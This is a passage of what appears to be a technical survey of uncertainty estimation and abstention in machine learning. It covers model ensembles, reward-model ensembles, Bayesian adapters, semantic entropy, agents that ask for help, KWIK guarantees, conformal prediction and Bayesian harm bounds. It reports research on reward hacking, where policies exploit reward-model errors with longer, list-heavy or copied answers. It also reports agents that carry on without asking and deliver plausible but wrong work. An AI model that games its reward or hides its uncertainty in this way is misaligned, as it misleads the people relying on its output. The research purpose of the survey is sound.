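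A change in class frequencies is nearly as hard to detect. Suppose a screening model, at its fixed threshold, is wrong about 1% of the healthy eyes it grades and 10% of the diseased ones. If a tenth of the graded eyes are diseased, its selective risk is 1.9%, but in a clinic where half are diseased, it is 5.5%. No single photograph is unusual, so there is no reason to expect the ensemble members to disagree more about any of them. The retinal and chest X-ray tasks of Roschewitz and colleagues combine this kind of change with new scanners and new populations, so we cannot tell from their results how much each contributed.

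When the inputs do change, disagreement rises only if the change affects something the networks use and the networks respond to it differently. The El Niño shift met both conditions. The variability of the ocean and winds changed substantially in the tropical Pacific, the region that most influenced the forecasts, and networks that had never seen such patterns extrapolated differently.

A new signal in pixels that were always black during training would fail the first condition, because weight decay makes every member ignore those pixels. The US tank in sun fails the second if all the members have learned to sort by brightness and so react to the sunshine in the same way. The digit classifiers that were confident about letters probably failed for a similar reason, at least for letters that look like a particular digit.

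This account fits the results, but none of these studies was designed to test it, and it is hard to apply in advance. A user can check whether the inputs have changed by comparing new data with old, but needs the members' predictions to see whether they respond differently to the change. If the members all agree, the user still doesn't know whether they are right.

Hofman and colleagues describe an ensemble of decision trees that receives the true label after every prediction on a stream of data. When the inputs moved abruptly into a new region, the ensemble's epistemic uncertainty jumped, then subsided as labels from that region arrived. Its aleatoric uncertainty stayed high because those labels were noisy. An ensemble that gets labels only when it abstains would learn in the same way from shifts that make its members disagree, but it would never receive labels from a shift on which they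 all agree.

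## Ensembles built from one pretrained model

A deep ensemble of image networks takes a few extra training runs. A large language model, however, first learns to predict text from an enormous collection (pretraining), and few developers could repeat that five times to get an uncertainty score. Memory is another obstacle. Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023) point out in *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning* that holding one of the most capable models in memory is already hard, and holding five is often impossible.

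Researchers therefore pretrain one model and create every ensemble member from it by fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on a particular task. The members differ only in the random initial weights of a new final layer, the order of the training examples or a small set of added weights.

This leaves out the uncertainty that comes from pretraining. Let p stand for the pretraining run and f(x) for the prediction after fine-tuning. The total variance is

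Var[f(x)] = E[Var(f(x) | p)] + Var(E[f(x) | p]).

E[Var(f(x) | p)] is the spread among models fine-tuned from the same base p, averaged over bases. Var(E[f(x) | p]) measures how much the mean prediction varies from one base to another, which an ensemble built from one base cannot estimate.

Suppose half of all pretraining runs produce a base that always learns to sort tanks by brightness, and the other half produce one that always learns the tank type. Five ensemble members with separate bases will all learn brightness about 3% of the time (1 in 32). Five members with a shared base will all learn brightness half the time, and they will never disagree. Large networks already tend to disagree less than small ones, and sharing a base reduces their disagreement further.

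### Reward models that do not know where they err

Much of the evidence comes from reward models, which score a language model's answers. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learns scores r₁ and r₂ such that σ(r₂ − r₁) is the probability that people prefer the second. Developers then train the language model, called the policy, to produce answers that score highly. They could use a good uncertainty estimate to pick the comparisons most worth labelling and to detect when the policy has found answers that the reward model misjudges.

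In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) tested the first use on summaries of Reddit posts. They copied one pretrained model several times, gave each copy a new random final layer, and fine-tuned all its weights on a random half of the comparisons. They then used the ensemble to select 4,096 comparisons for labelling, each from 16 random candidates. Choosing the comparison on which the members disagreed most, or the one whose predicted probability was closest to 50%, worked no better than choosing at random.

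Paplhám and colleagues found with images that active learning can fail even when the uncertainty estimates are right, so this result alone does not show that the ensemble's estimates are poor. Gleave and Irving's other experiment is stronger evidence that they are. They trained a reward model on all the human data, treated its probabilities as the truth, and trained ensembles on labels drawn from it, so they could calculate each ensemble's real error on every comparison. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three members and only 0.36 with 42, in the best case they found. Yet the reward models' predicted probabilities for the human comparisons were well calibrated, so checking calibration would not have revealed the problem.

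Gleave and Irving suspected that the shared base model was the problem. They noted that active selection had helped in about three quarters of tasks when Paul Christiano and colleagues used a similar method in simulated robotics and Atari games. But Gleave and Irving did not pretrain several base models, and they studied only summaries.

### Whether an ensemble stops a policy from exploiting errors

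A policy that trains against a fixed reward model eventually finds answers that score well and are bad. Researchers call this overoptimization or reward hacking. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tried to prevent it with five reward models that shared a base and differed in the seed of the final layer and the order of the data. They combined the five scores in three ways:

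- the mean;
- the lowest score;
- the mean minus λ times the variance.

If the scores are 3, 3, 3, 3 and −2, the mean is 2 and the variance is 4. With λ = 0.5, the penalised score is 0, and the lowest score is −2. Either rule gives the policy a low reward for the answer because one member scored it low. If all five members give it a 3, it gets a 3 under every rule.

Coste and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters, rather than people, to label preferences and judge the results. The ensemble members were much smaller, with 44 million parameters in the main tests. In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n answers and returns the one with the highest score. With n up to 12,500, ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% over a single reward model, and by about 75% when a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong. The two cautious rules showed no overoptimization,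 but the mean showed some when labels were noisy.

Under reinforcement learning, which changes the policy's weights, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization but did not remove it. Adding to them a penalty of 0.01 for straying from the original policy removed it with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which reduced performance considerably.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a less favourable conclusion in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained five language models that differed only in random seed, which also determined the sample of text each one saw, and fine-tuned each five times. The resulting 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data but disagreed on the answers a policy would pick. When two of the largest reward models (3 billion parameters) scored 64 summaries of the same post, they gave the same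 summary the top score 43% of the time if they shared a pretrained model and 26% of the time if they did not.

The table shows how often a larger reward model rated the chosen answer higher than one from the original policy. Each ensemble has five members and uses their mean score.

| Reward model | Summaries, best of 64 | Assistant answers, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Ensemble, one base | 87.3% | 80.5% |
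| Ensemble, five bases | 90.0% | 81.6% |

Separate bases roughly doubled the gain on summaries, which supports Gleave and Irving's suspicion. But even these ensembles failed under strong optimization. When Eisenstein and colleagues, using the smallest reward models, weakened the penalty for diverging from the original policy from 0.03 to 0.01, the larger model's score for the summaries fell from −0.46 to −1.78 with a single reward model, and from −0.34 to −0.82 with an ensemble built on five bases.

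Training against the ensemble also changed how the policies wrote. About 8% of the assistant answers in the human data were lists, compared with about half of the policies' answers after training. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the post. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote short summaries and left out the numbers. All the ensemble members rewarded these habits, so measuring their disagreement did not detect the problem.

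The two studies conflict partly because they measured different things. Coste and colleagues defined the gold model's scores as the truth, so if it gave long answers high scores for no good reason, a policy that wrote long answers counted as doing well. Eisenstein and colleagues started from human preferences, and they found more reward hacking when they used a judge that had not been trained on the same preference data. They also trained each policy roughly to convergence at every penalty strength, whereas Coste and colleagues followed single runs over time. Coste and colleagues have good evidence that ensembles suppress errors that only one member makes, but their design could not reveal an error that the gold model shared.

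Later theory supports this. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as unbiased reward models are added to an ensemble, the policy trained on their average approaches the one that the true reward would produce. If the models share a bias, the policy instead approaches the one that the biased average would produce. Penalising the variance across the models does not help, because it does not measure a bias they share.

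If most of the useful variety comes from differences between pretrained models, fine-tuning several separate copies of one model may be wasteful. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) put three small output layers on one shared network, and this did about as well as three full reward models.

### Adapters

A low-rank adapter (LoRA) reduces the resources needed for fine-tuning by keeping the pretrained weights fixed. For a layer with an n × d weight matrix W₀, the developer trains two matrices, B (n × r) and A (r × d), and the layer uses W₀ + BA. The rank r is small, often 8. If n and d are both 4,096 and r is 8, W₀ has 16.8 million entries, while A and B together have 65,536, or about 0.4% as many.

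An adapter ensemble keeps one copy of the base and trains several adapters with different seeds. A Bayesian adapter replaces the single trained adapter with a probability distribution over its entries and averages the predictions of several draws. The methods for choosing that distribution are scaled-down versions of those for whole networks:

- Laplace adapters apply the Laplace approximation to a trained adapter.
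- BLoB applies Bayes by Backprop to the entries of A.
- ScalaBL puts r random numbers between B and A, and learns only their means and variances.
- TFB adds random noise to a trained adapter and looks for the largest amount that keeps its performance within a set tolerance.

*Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues, 2025) introduced ScalaBL, which needs only about 1,000 extra parameters and can use a base model four times as large as in earlier work. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that instead randomly switches off some of the r components, much as dropout switches off units. All of these distributions describe uncertainty about the adapter, but the base W₀ stays fixed in every draw, so they miss the same pretraining term as an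 ensemble does.

### How well adapters know their limits

*Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent test, compared adapter ensembles, dropout and the four Bayesian adapters above with ordinary adapters on Qwen3 models, using ten members or draws each. On a standard set of science questions, an ordinary adapter with temperature scaling did about as well as BLoB and TFB at every model size.

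They attribute part of this to the usual test sets, on which fine-tuning hardly matters. On one, it raised accuracy only from 91.2% to 91.8%. The adapter then has little uncertainty to represent, and the Bayesian method mostly recalibrates the base model's existing predictions. Fine-tuning can also do harm. On a set of illustrated mathematics problems, it raised accuracy from 50.2% to 51.3% but also raised the average log loss from 1.75 to 4.76, which means the model had become far more confident in its wrong answers.

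Bayesian adapters helped most when training data were scarce. On a common-sense task with training sets of several sizes, they had better uncertainty scores than ordinary adapters when there were few examples, but the difference vanished as the sets got larger. When the model chose its own training examples, ten at a time, from questions about matching a plotted curve to its equation, all the Bayesian adapters except Laplace had a lower log loss than ordinary adapters. That experiment changed both the training method and the selection rule, so better selection may not explain the lower loss.

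The same group tested the methods under distribution shift by adding noise to radiology images. Accuracy fell for every method. Ordinary adapters kept a low entropy on the questions they got wrong, while the Bayesian ones became much less certain. Temperature scaling was again competitive. High entropy on wrong answers helps a model abstain only if its right answers have lower entropy, and the test did not measure coverage or selective risk at a fixed threshold.

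Other results are consistent with this. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) compares its variational method with eight others on six common-sense benchmarks. The method had the best accuracy on five but the best calibration on only two. In *LoRA-Ensemble* (2024), a single network with an adapter was better calibrated in most experiments than an ensemble of 16 fully trained networks. Disagreement can't explain this result, because a single network has no other members to disagree with. Restricting how far fine-tuning can move the weights seems to prevent some overconfidence by itself, and calibration sometimes got worse again when the adapter's rank was set too high.

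Adapters save memory more than time. Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues found that most methods needed no more memory than one ordinary adapter, because they ran their draws one after another. But every draw required another pass through the whole base model, so all the sampling methods were much slower.

Noisy images are also an easy kind of shift for an ensemble to detect, since the inputs visibly change. *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) examines ensembles of world models, which predict what will follow a robot's action. The members share a frozen image encoder, as adapters share a base model. Their disagreement rose most when the lighting changed, but stayed flat or fell when the floor became slippery or the arm sluggish, although the same action now had a different result. Comparing the predictions with the actual results would reveal such a change, but only after the robot had acted.

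### One model's answers and several models' answers

A language model usually picks its words at random according to the probabilities it computes, so asking it the same question ten times can yield ten different answers. Sampling answers this way is a substitute for an ensemble that takes less compute. Semantic entropy, a common score based on such samples, groups the answers by meaning, so that "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" count as the same, and takes the entropy of the groups.

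The spread comes from one set of weights, which makes it something other than disagreement between models. In the earlier formulas it corresponds to a member's own entropy. Suppose someone asks a model each of these questions ten times:

| Question | Sampled answers | Semantic entropy | A separately pretrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year of an obscure poet | ten different guesses | 3.3 bits | other guesses |
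| "Name a prime number" | ten different primes | 3.3 bits | other primes |
| Capital of Australia, learned wrongly | "Sydney" ten times | 0 | perhaps "Canberra" |

Sampling shows that the model is guessing about the poet. It also wrongly flags the primes as uncertain, although they are all correct. It misses the error about the capital, and taking a hundred samples would not change that. An ensemble fine-tuned from the same base would probably give "Sydney" too, because the mistake came from pretraining. Only a model with different pretraining has much chance of giving a different answer.

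Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much this matters. They asked four models trivia and science questions, drew 15 extra answers to each question, and called an error self-consistent if all the answers had the same wrong meaning. When errors varied, a random wrong answer had higher semantic entropy than a random right one 82% to 92% of the time. When errors were self-consistent, this happened only 36% to 54% of the time, which is around chance and often below it. The rate can fall below chance because a self-consistent error has practically zero entropy by definition, while right answers sometimes vary.

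Larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many self-consistent ones. Other models seldom shared these self-consistent errors. Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. Tan and colleagues therefore trained a small classifier on the internal activity of a second model as it read the first one's answer. Combining this with a similar classifier on the original model improved detection of self-consistent errors in every test, in one case from 73% to 83%.

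Those models are now old, and newer ones usually reason at length before they answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, drew eight samples per problem from two Qwen3 models whose reasoning can be switched on and off without changing the weights. Reasoning cut the average share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right from 37% to 14%. But in all ten comparisons, it also made two wrong answers to the same problem more likely to match. With the smaller model, they matched 51% of the time, up from 38%, on mathematics problems and 77% of the time, up from 65%, on hard science questions. The remaining errors are therefore harder to find by sampling.

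Comparing different models is therefore the more promising check. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026), a second model processes the first model's answer in a single pass. The score is either how unlikely the second model rates the answer or how uncertain its predictions are. On three benchmarks, this beat scores that used only the first model and took a similar amount of computation. On multiple-choice knowledge questions, the second model had to be different from the first but not more capable. Semantic entropy can still be more accurate overall, but it takes ten to a hundred times as much computation, or more.

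Separately developed models still share much of their training text, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) instead puts several output layers on one shared encoder, and the driving agent asks an expert for advice when they disagree. This takes little compute, but none of the layers can use information the encoder discards. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) shows how a different model can help. The developers discovered their first silently wrong translation because a second model, which they had tried only to save money, disagreed with their usual one.

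### Agents that ask for help

An agent that acts step by step can use an uncertainty score to decide when to hand over to someone more competent. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tests this in CoinRun, a video game. During training the coin was always at the far right, so the agent learned to run right. In the test levels the coin could be anywhere, and the agent often jumped over it. As in the tank problem, two goals coincided in the training data, here getting the coin and running right.

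The agent could ask an expert, a second network trained on the test levels, to choose its next move. Deciding when to ask using any of five scores of the agent's uncertainty about its own move worked better than never asking, but worse than asking equally often at random moments. The agent was mostly confident as it passed the coin and became uncertain only at the right-hand wall, when it was too late. Deciding based on scores of how unusual the scene looked worked about as well as asking at random.

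Trinh and colleagues showed that much better timing was possible by training a helper directly on the test levels, which a real user could not do. It far outperformed asking at random. Given the raw image, it requested help in 11.4% of steps with the coin in view and never otherwise. Given only the agent's internal features, it requested help more often without the coin in view (13.4%) than with it (6.1%), probably because those features contained little information about the coin. An ensemble of such agents might have had the same problem, since none of them ever needed to detect the coin.

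*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 23 methods in 19 environments, including mazes, video games and simulated robot arms. No method was best in more than three environments. Asking for help at random, at a frequency tuned in advance, was among the strongest methods. In most of the harder environments, all the methods fell well short of a helper trained on the test conditions. Both studies show that a single agent's confidence is a poor guide to when to ask for help, but they don't show the same for ensemble disagreement, which neither used.

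Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, did test disagreement, in a robot policy that follows spoken-style instructions in simulated household tasks. They compared an ensemble of two policies with a score from one policy, which measures how far a new situation lies from the training demonstrations. The score is the variance of a Gaussian process,

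u(z) = k(z, z) − k(z, Z)(K + λI)⁻¹k(Z, z),

where z is the policy's internal representation of the situation, Z holds those of the demonstrations, k measures similarity, K contains the similarities among the demonstrations, and λ is a small constant. It is close to 1 far from every demonstration and close to 0 at one.

The distance score was up to 50 times faster than the ensemble and about as good at predicting which tasks would fail, choosing new demonstrations and deciding which situations to refer to a stronger policy. When the researchers altered the camera view, instructions or robot state, one version was better than the ensemble at choosing which situations within a task to refer. Keller and colleagues caution that the standard test mostly measures how well a score recognises which tasks the demonstrations cover, and measures little of its ability to predict which attempts at a given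 task will fail. The method also needs a base model whose representations separate unfamiliar situations from familiar ones, so it would miss any feature that the base model ignores.

For agents built on language models, getting an uncertainty signal and using it well are separate problems. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) has a weaker model keep a running estimate of its chance of success and hand over to a stronger one when that is worthwhile. Its bound on the resulting losses depends on how well calibrated the estimate is, and in simulations the method failed when calibration was poor. *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) evaluates 14 uncertainty scores by the decisions they support, and stresses that intervening may not work even when a failure is predicted accurately, because the available help may not be able to rescue the task.

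On *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), where tasks lack information that only a person can supply, most frontier agents carried on without asking for it and delivered plausible but wrong work. Claude models often detected the uncertainty but did not act on it. Reinforcement learning made a model with 32 billion parameters better at asking and at finishing the tasks, including in domains it had not trained on. The reward measured both what share of its questions were necessary and what share of the necessary questions it asked, so the model could not succeed by asking about everything.

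## What a guarantee against errors requires, and which methods have one

Enumeration answers only when every rule that fits the data agrees. It never makes an error, and it asks a limited number of questions. The proof relies on three conditions:

- The true rule is in the set of rules that the learner starts with.
- The learner never drops a rule that still fits the data.
- Each ⊥ brings a label that removes at least one rule.

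Because the true rule always survives, the surviving rules can agree only on the right answer. The set is finite and each removal shrinks it, so the number of questions is limited. Li and colleagues' definition of KWIK treats accuracy and the number of questions (⊥s) as separate requirements. The limit on questions should hold even if the true rule is missing from the set, although the answers may then be wrong.

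### Why five trained networks fall short

An ensemble of five networks meets none of these conditions. Some setting of the weights may give the correct rule for classifying tanks, so realizability may hold for the architecture. But the ensemble compares only five settings, and one of them would have to give the correct rule.

Training also leaves out rules that fit the data. Each run ends at one setting of the weights and never examines many others that fit equally well. The ensemble may therefore lack the tank-type rule before it is given any new input, even though that rule fits every training photograph.

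Even when a member of the ensemble has learned a rule, a score that averages over members can give that rule too little weight to trigger abstention. Suppose 99 networks out of 100 have learned brightness and one has learned tank type, and each gives its preferred label a probability of 0.99. On a US tank in sun, an enumeration learner would abstain because the two rules disagree. The ensemble's mutual information is 0.06 bits, so an ensemble that abstains above 0.1 bits would answer "Soviet".

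After an ensemble abstains and receives a label, its developers usually add the example to the training data and retrain. Retraining changes all five networks, and nothing ensures that the new ones will agree about similar inputs. Developers could instead delete every network that got the example wrong, but after at most four such deletions, a single network would answer everything, with no assurance that it was right. If the label contradicted all five networks, none would remain.

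The tank data show the result when all five networks have learned brightness. The table covers four consecutive photographs. The enumeration learner starts with the tank-type rule and the brightness rule, and the ensemble abstains whenever its members disagree.

| Photograph | Enumeration learner | Five brightness networks |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet tank, sun | "Soviet", right | "Soviet", right |
| US tank, sun | ⊥, then deletes the brightness rule | "Soviet", wrong |
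| Soviet tank, cloud | "Soviet", right | "US", wrong |
| US tank, sun | "US", right | "Soviet", wrong |

The ensemble never abstains, so it never gets the label that would reveal its mistake. It would misclassify every further photograph of a US tank in sun.

### An ensemble that keeps the promise

Li and colleagues describe an ensemble that does have a guarantee, the union algorithm. Its k members are KWIK learners, each for a different hypothesis class, and at least one class must contain the true rule. The ensemble returns ⊥ if any member abstains or if two members give different values. It then uses the label to train the members that abstained and removes those that were wrong. The number of ⊥s is at most the sum of the members' own limits plus k − 1. The k − 1 term covers disagreements, since each one removes at least one member and the correct member always stays.

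In one example, an ensemble has two members. The first assumes that the output is the distance from x to an unknown point, and the second assumes that it is a linear function of x. Both abstain on x = 2 and x = 8, and then receive the correct outputs, 2 and 4. Under the first member's assumption, the point must be 4. Under the second's, the function must be x/3 + 4/3. For x = 1 they predict 3 and 5/3, so the ensemble abstains again. The correct output is 3, which eliminates the second member, and every later answer is correct.

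Unlike five networks trained on the same photographs, each of these members abstains when its own data does not determine the answer. So when they agree, each class on its own allows only one possible value.

Noise makes such an ensemble learn much more slowly. When labels are random and the members predict their probabilities, one label can't prove a member wrong, so the ensemble has to add up each member's squared errors over many disagreements before removing one. For two members, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula allows about 3,300 ⊥s ("I don't know" answers) to choose between them, compared with one when there is no noise.

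### How the number of questions grows

Noise also raises the known limit on abstentions for linear rules. With d features and exact labels, a KWIK learner abstains at most d times. For noisy labels, Li and colleagues cite an algorithm by Alexander Strehl and Michael Littman with a limit of Õ(d³/ε⁴), where Õ leaves out constants and logarithms. The algorithm fits the weights by least squares and answers only if it has seen enough similar inputs and those inputs determine the prediction well. For ten features and ε = 0.1, d³/ε⁴ is ten million, compared with a limit of ten abstentions without noise. For a thousand features, about the size of many networks' last layers, it is 10¹³. These are upper limits for one algorithm, and a better one might abstain less.

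For some classes, no KWIK algorithm can do well. One example is the class of conjunctions of Boolean variables, which are rules such as "true if x₁, x₄ and x₇ are all true". With n variables, a learner that is allowed to err can guess "false" when unsure and make at most n + 1 mistakes. According to Li and colleagues, a KWIK learner, which is not allowed to err, may need to answer ⊥ on the order of 2^(n/2) times.

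If the n variables are sorted into n/2 pairs, there are 2^(n/2) conjunctions that use exactly one variable from each pair. For each conjunction, an adversary can present an input in which only that conjunction's variables are true. That conjunction gives "true" and all the others give "false", so the learner must abstain, and the label "false" rules out only that one conjunction. With 100 variables, the learner may have to abstain about 10¹⁵ times to avoid at most 101 mistakes.

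Neural networks have the same difficulty. When inputs are either 0 or 1, one ReLU unit can compute the conjunction of k inputs by adding them, subtracting k − 1 and replacing a negative result with zero. Any class of networks that can contain such a unit therefore includes these conjunctions, and a KWIK learner for the whole class would have to handle them too. Faster computers would not help, because the learner would still need too many labels.

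All these limits assume that the true rule is in the class. Li and colleagues left open the case where it is not. Szita and Szepesvári (2011), in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, studied a version in which the class only has to approximate the true rule. An efficient learner of this kind still gives an efficient reinforcement learning algorithm, but learning can be substantially slower than in the standard framework, even on simple problems.

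A small example suggests one reason. Suppose the best rule in the class may be off by up to 0.1, and two remaining rules predict 0.4 and 0.6. The learner abstains and observes the label 0.5. Both rules are within 0.1 of the label, so the learner can't rule out either one. To avoid abstentions that don't eliminate any rules, it has to accept less accurate answers.

### Bounds from held-out data

Another approach doesn't require realizability, but it doesn't protect against an adversary who chooses the inputs. It treats the network and its uncertainty score as a black box and measures how often the network's answers are wrong on labelled examples held out of training. Yonatan Geifman and Ran El-Yaniv applied it to deep networks in 2017.

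Suppose a user fixes a threshold, and the model answers 800 held-out images and gets 16 wrong. The observed selective risk is 2%, but this may be partly luck. To account for that, the user finds the highest true error rate at which 16 or fewer errors would still occur at least 5% of the time. This rate is about 3.0%, so the user can state with 95% confidence that the selective risk is no higher. If the user tries ten thresholds and picks the best, each test must use 0.5% instead of 5%, which raises the limit to about 3.7%.

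The bound holds even if no model class contains the true rule and the uncertainty score is poor, though a poor score reduces coverage. If ensemble members often agree on wrong answers, those errors appear in the held-out count, and the user has to either lower the threshold, so that the model abstains more often, or give up on the target.

Conformal prediction makes a different promise, about sets of labels. A common version works as follows.

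1. Set aside n labelled examples that the model did not train on.
2. For each, compute a score that is high when the model gave the correct label a low probability, such as one minus that probability.
3. Sort the scores and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the cut-off.
4. For a new input, return every label whose score does not exceed the cut-off.

The returned set misses the correct label with probability at most α. If the new example comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks. With n = 99 and α = 0.05, the cut-off is the 95th smallest score. The new score exceeds this cut-off only if it ranks 96th or higher out of 100, which has a probability of 5%.

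A model can use these sets to abstain by answering only when the set contains exactly one label. But the 5% limit applies to all inputs, including those on which the model abstains. If the model answers a fifth of the inputs, and all the sets that omit the correct label are among them, a quarter of its answers are wrong. The limit is also an average over all kinds of input. If US tanks in sun make up 1% of the photographs, the model can be wrong about every one of them and still meet the 5% limit.

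Both methods need future inputs to resemble the held-out ones. Suppose a user tests the five brightness networks on 300 new photographs from the original two days, and the networks classify all of them correctly. The user can then state with 95% confidence that the error rate on photographs from those days is below 1%, but the networks will still misclassify every US tank photographed in sun.

### Answering only when all consistent models agree

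Khani, Rinard and Liang (2016), in *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings*, kept KWIK's ban on errors and found a way to compare infinitely many models. Their system translates questions about US geography into database queries. They assume that each word contributes the same pieces to the query, whatever the other words are. A matrix M records these contributions. Each row of a matrix S counts the words in one training question, and the matching row of T counts the pieces of its query, so M must satisfy SM = T.

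The system answers a new question only if every M that satisfies SM = T gives the same query. In a linear version of the problem, this happens exactly when the new question is a linear combination of the training questions. For example, "area of Ohio" equals "cities in Ohio" minus "cities in Iowa" plus "area of Iowa". The KWIK learner for road costs used the same rule.

Two suitably random matrices are enough to check whether all the allowed matrices agree on an input, so the system doesn't have to examine every one. The allowed matrices form a convex set, and the output depends linearly on the matrix. If the allowed matrices disagree about an input, those that give any particular output form a lower-dimensional slice of the set. The chance that two random matrices fall in the same slice is zero, just as two random points in a square almost never have exactly the same height. So if the two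 agree, all the others do too.

Two models can therefore reveal uncertainty that five networks do not. In the linear tank model with weight w₁ on tank type and w₂ on brightness, the training data fix only the sum w₁ + w₂, say at 5. The logit of "Soviet" for a US tank in sun is w₂ − w₁. Two random solutions might be (3, 2) and (1, 4), which give logits of −1 and 3, so the learner abstains. Networks trained with weight decay would all arrive at (2.5, 2.5) and agree exactly.

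The argument doesn't apply to deep networks, whose outputs are not linear in their weights. If half the networks that fit the data sort by brightness, two picked at random will both do so a quarter of the time.

Khani and colleagues prove that the system's answers are always correct if the true mapping is in the class. No learner with the same class and guarantee could answer more questions, because on every question where the system abstains, two mappings that fit the data give different outputs. An adversary who chooses the inputs can only make the system abstain more often. If some training labels are wrong, the user can set a limit on the number of wrong labels and keep every mapping that fits within that limit, which preserves the guarantee but leads to more abstentions.

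After training on 600 GeoQuery questions, the system recovered the pieces of the query for 70% of the 280 test questions and the complete query for 59%, without an error. Real language violates the assumption that words contribute independently, although using pairs of adjacent words helped with words that have several meanings. The result is encouraging, but 59% of 280 is only about 165 answers. By the held-out method, that many answers without an error are compatible with a true error rate of up to 1.8%.

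### Asking when the leading hypotheses disagree

Requiring all the rules that fit the data to agree doesn't work when outcomes are random, because no data can rule out a rule that gives every outcome some probability. Bayesian learners handle this by ranking rules instead of deleting them. Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013) proved tight limits on the total error of Bayesian sequence prediction and showed that it can serve as a KWIK learner, with bounds as good as the best known at the time.

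*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) applies the idea to an agent that imitates a person. The agent has a countable list of models of how the person might act, each with a prior weight.

1. It updates the weights, using only the actions that the person chose.
2. It selects the leading models. A model qualifies if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it.
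3. For each action, it takes the lowest probability that any leading model gives it.
4. It acts with those probabilities and asks the person with whatever probability is left over.

Suppose one leading model gives "Soviet" a probability of 0.9 and "US" 0.1, while another gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The agent picks each label with the lowest probability that either model gives it, which is 0.2 for "Soviet" and 0.1 for "US", and asks with the remaining probability of 0.7. If both models give each label 0.5, no probability remains for asking, and the agent picks a label at random, as the person would. The agent therefore asks only when the models disagree about the person's behaviour, however random that behaviour is.

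The true model stays among the leading ones for the whole run with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight. The questions also become rarer. If θ is the probability of asking at a given step and |A| is the number of actions, the expected sum of θ³ over all steps is at most

|A| (24/w + 12) / α³.

Bounding the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking is a weaker guarantee than KWIK's limit on the number of questions. If the agent asked with probability 1/√t at step t, that sum would be finite, but the agent would still ask about 2,000 questions in the first million steps and never stop asking.

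The bound is also very loose. Cohen and colleagues ran the agent on a toy problem in which a travel agent chooses restaurants for three fussy clients, with 531,441 candidate models and α set to 10⁻¹⁴. With equal prior weights, the true model drops out with probability at most 5 in a billion, but the limit on the sum of cubes is about 10⁵⁰. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the agent asked an average of about 487 questions, and no client left. Since a client needed a restaurant in three eighths of the steps, the agent asked in about 4% of the steps where it had a choice to make.

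Another theorem shows that if an event, such as a disaster, would be very unlikely with the person in charge, it stays unlikely with the imitator in charge, even in a world that never restarts. With two actions, 100 steps, α = 0.1 and an unusually favourable prior weight of one half on the truth, the bound is informative only if the event's probability under the person is below roughly 10⁻⁴⁶⁰. The theorem therefore establishes that safe imitation is possible in principle, but it can't be used to certify an actual agent.

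The guarantee holds only if w is greater than zero. This assumption is often called a "grain of truth" and is the Bayesian form of realizability. Cohen and colleagues name it as a main weakness of their results, along with the choice of α, which should be well below w even though nobody knows w. They also say realizability is infeasible in many real settings, because a computational model of a person will never match the person exactly.

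### Bounding the probability of harm

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, use similar mathematics to decide whether an agent's proposed action is safe enough. They compare the problem to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory of the world. If the members vote, the majority may overrule the one who correctly predicts harm. To guarantee an upper limit on the risk, one has to use the estimate of the most pessimistic member who is still credible.

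Their main theorem makes this exact for data that may depend on the agent's own behaviour. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every step and for every action,

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm among the leading theories.

They define the leading theories in the same way as the leading models of the imitator.

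The proof limits the chance that data will make the true theory look very improbable. Misleading observations can lower its posterior probability for a while, but the reciprocal of that probability never rises on average. The chance that the reciprocal ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is therefore at most δ. If it never grows that much, the true theory's posterior probability always stays above δ times its prior, which is more than α. Since the probabilities of all the theories add up to 1, the true theory then always qualifies as a leading theory, and the highest estimate of harm among the leading theories is at least as high as its own.

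Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler bound for independent observations from a fixed source. With such data, the posterior concentrates on the true theory, and the user needs only the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm. But the bound holds only after an unspecified number of observations, so a user can't tell when to start relying on it.

These rules were tested on a game with ten actions and 1,024 possible theories of the rewards, few enough to compute the posterior exactly. The game "explodes" if a reward is too high, to imitate a conflict between profit and safety. Each rule blocked actions whose estimated risk was above a limit.

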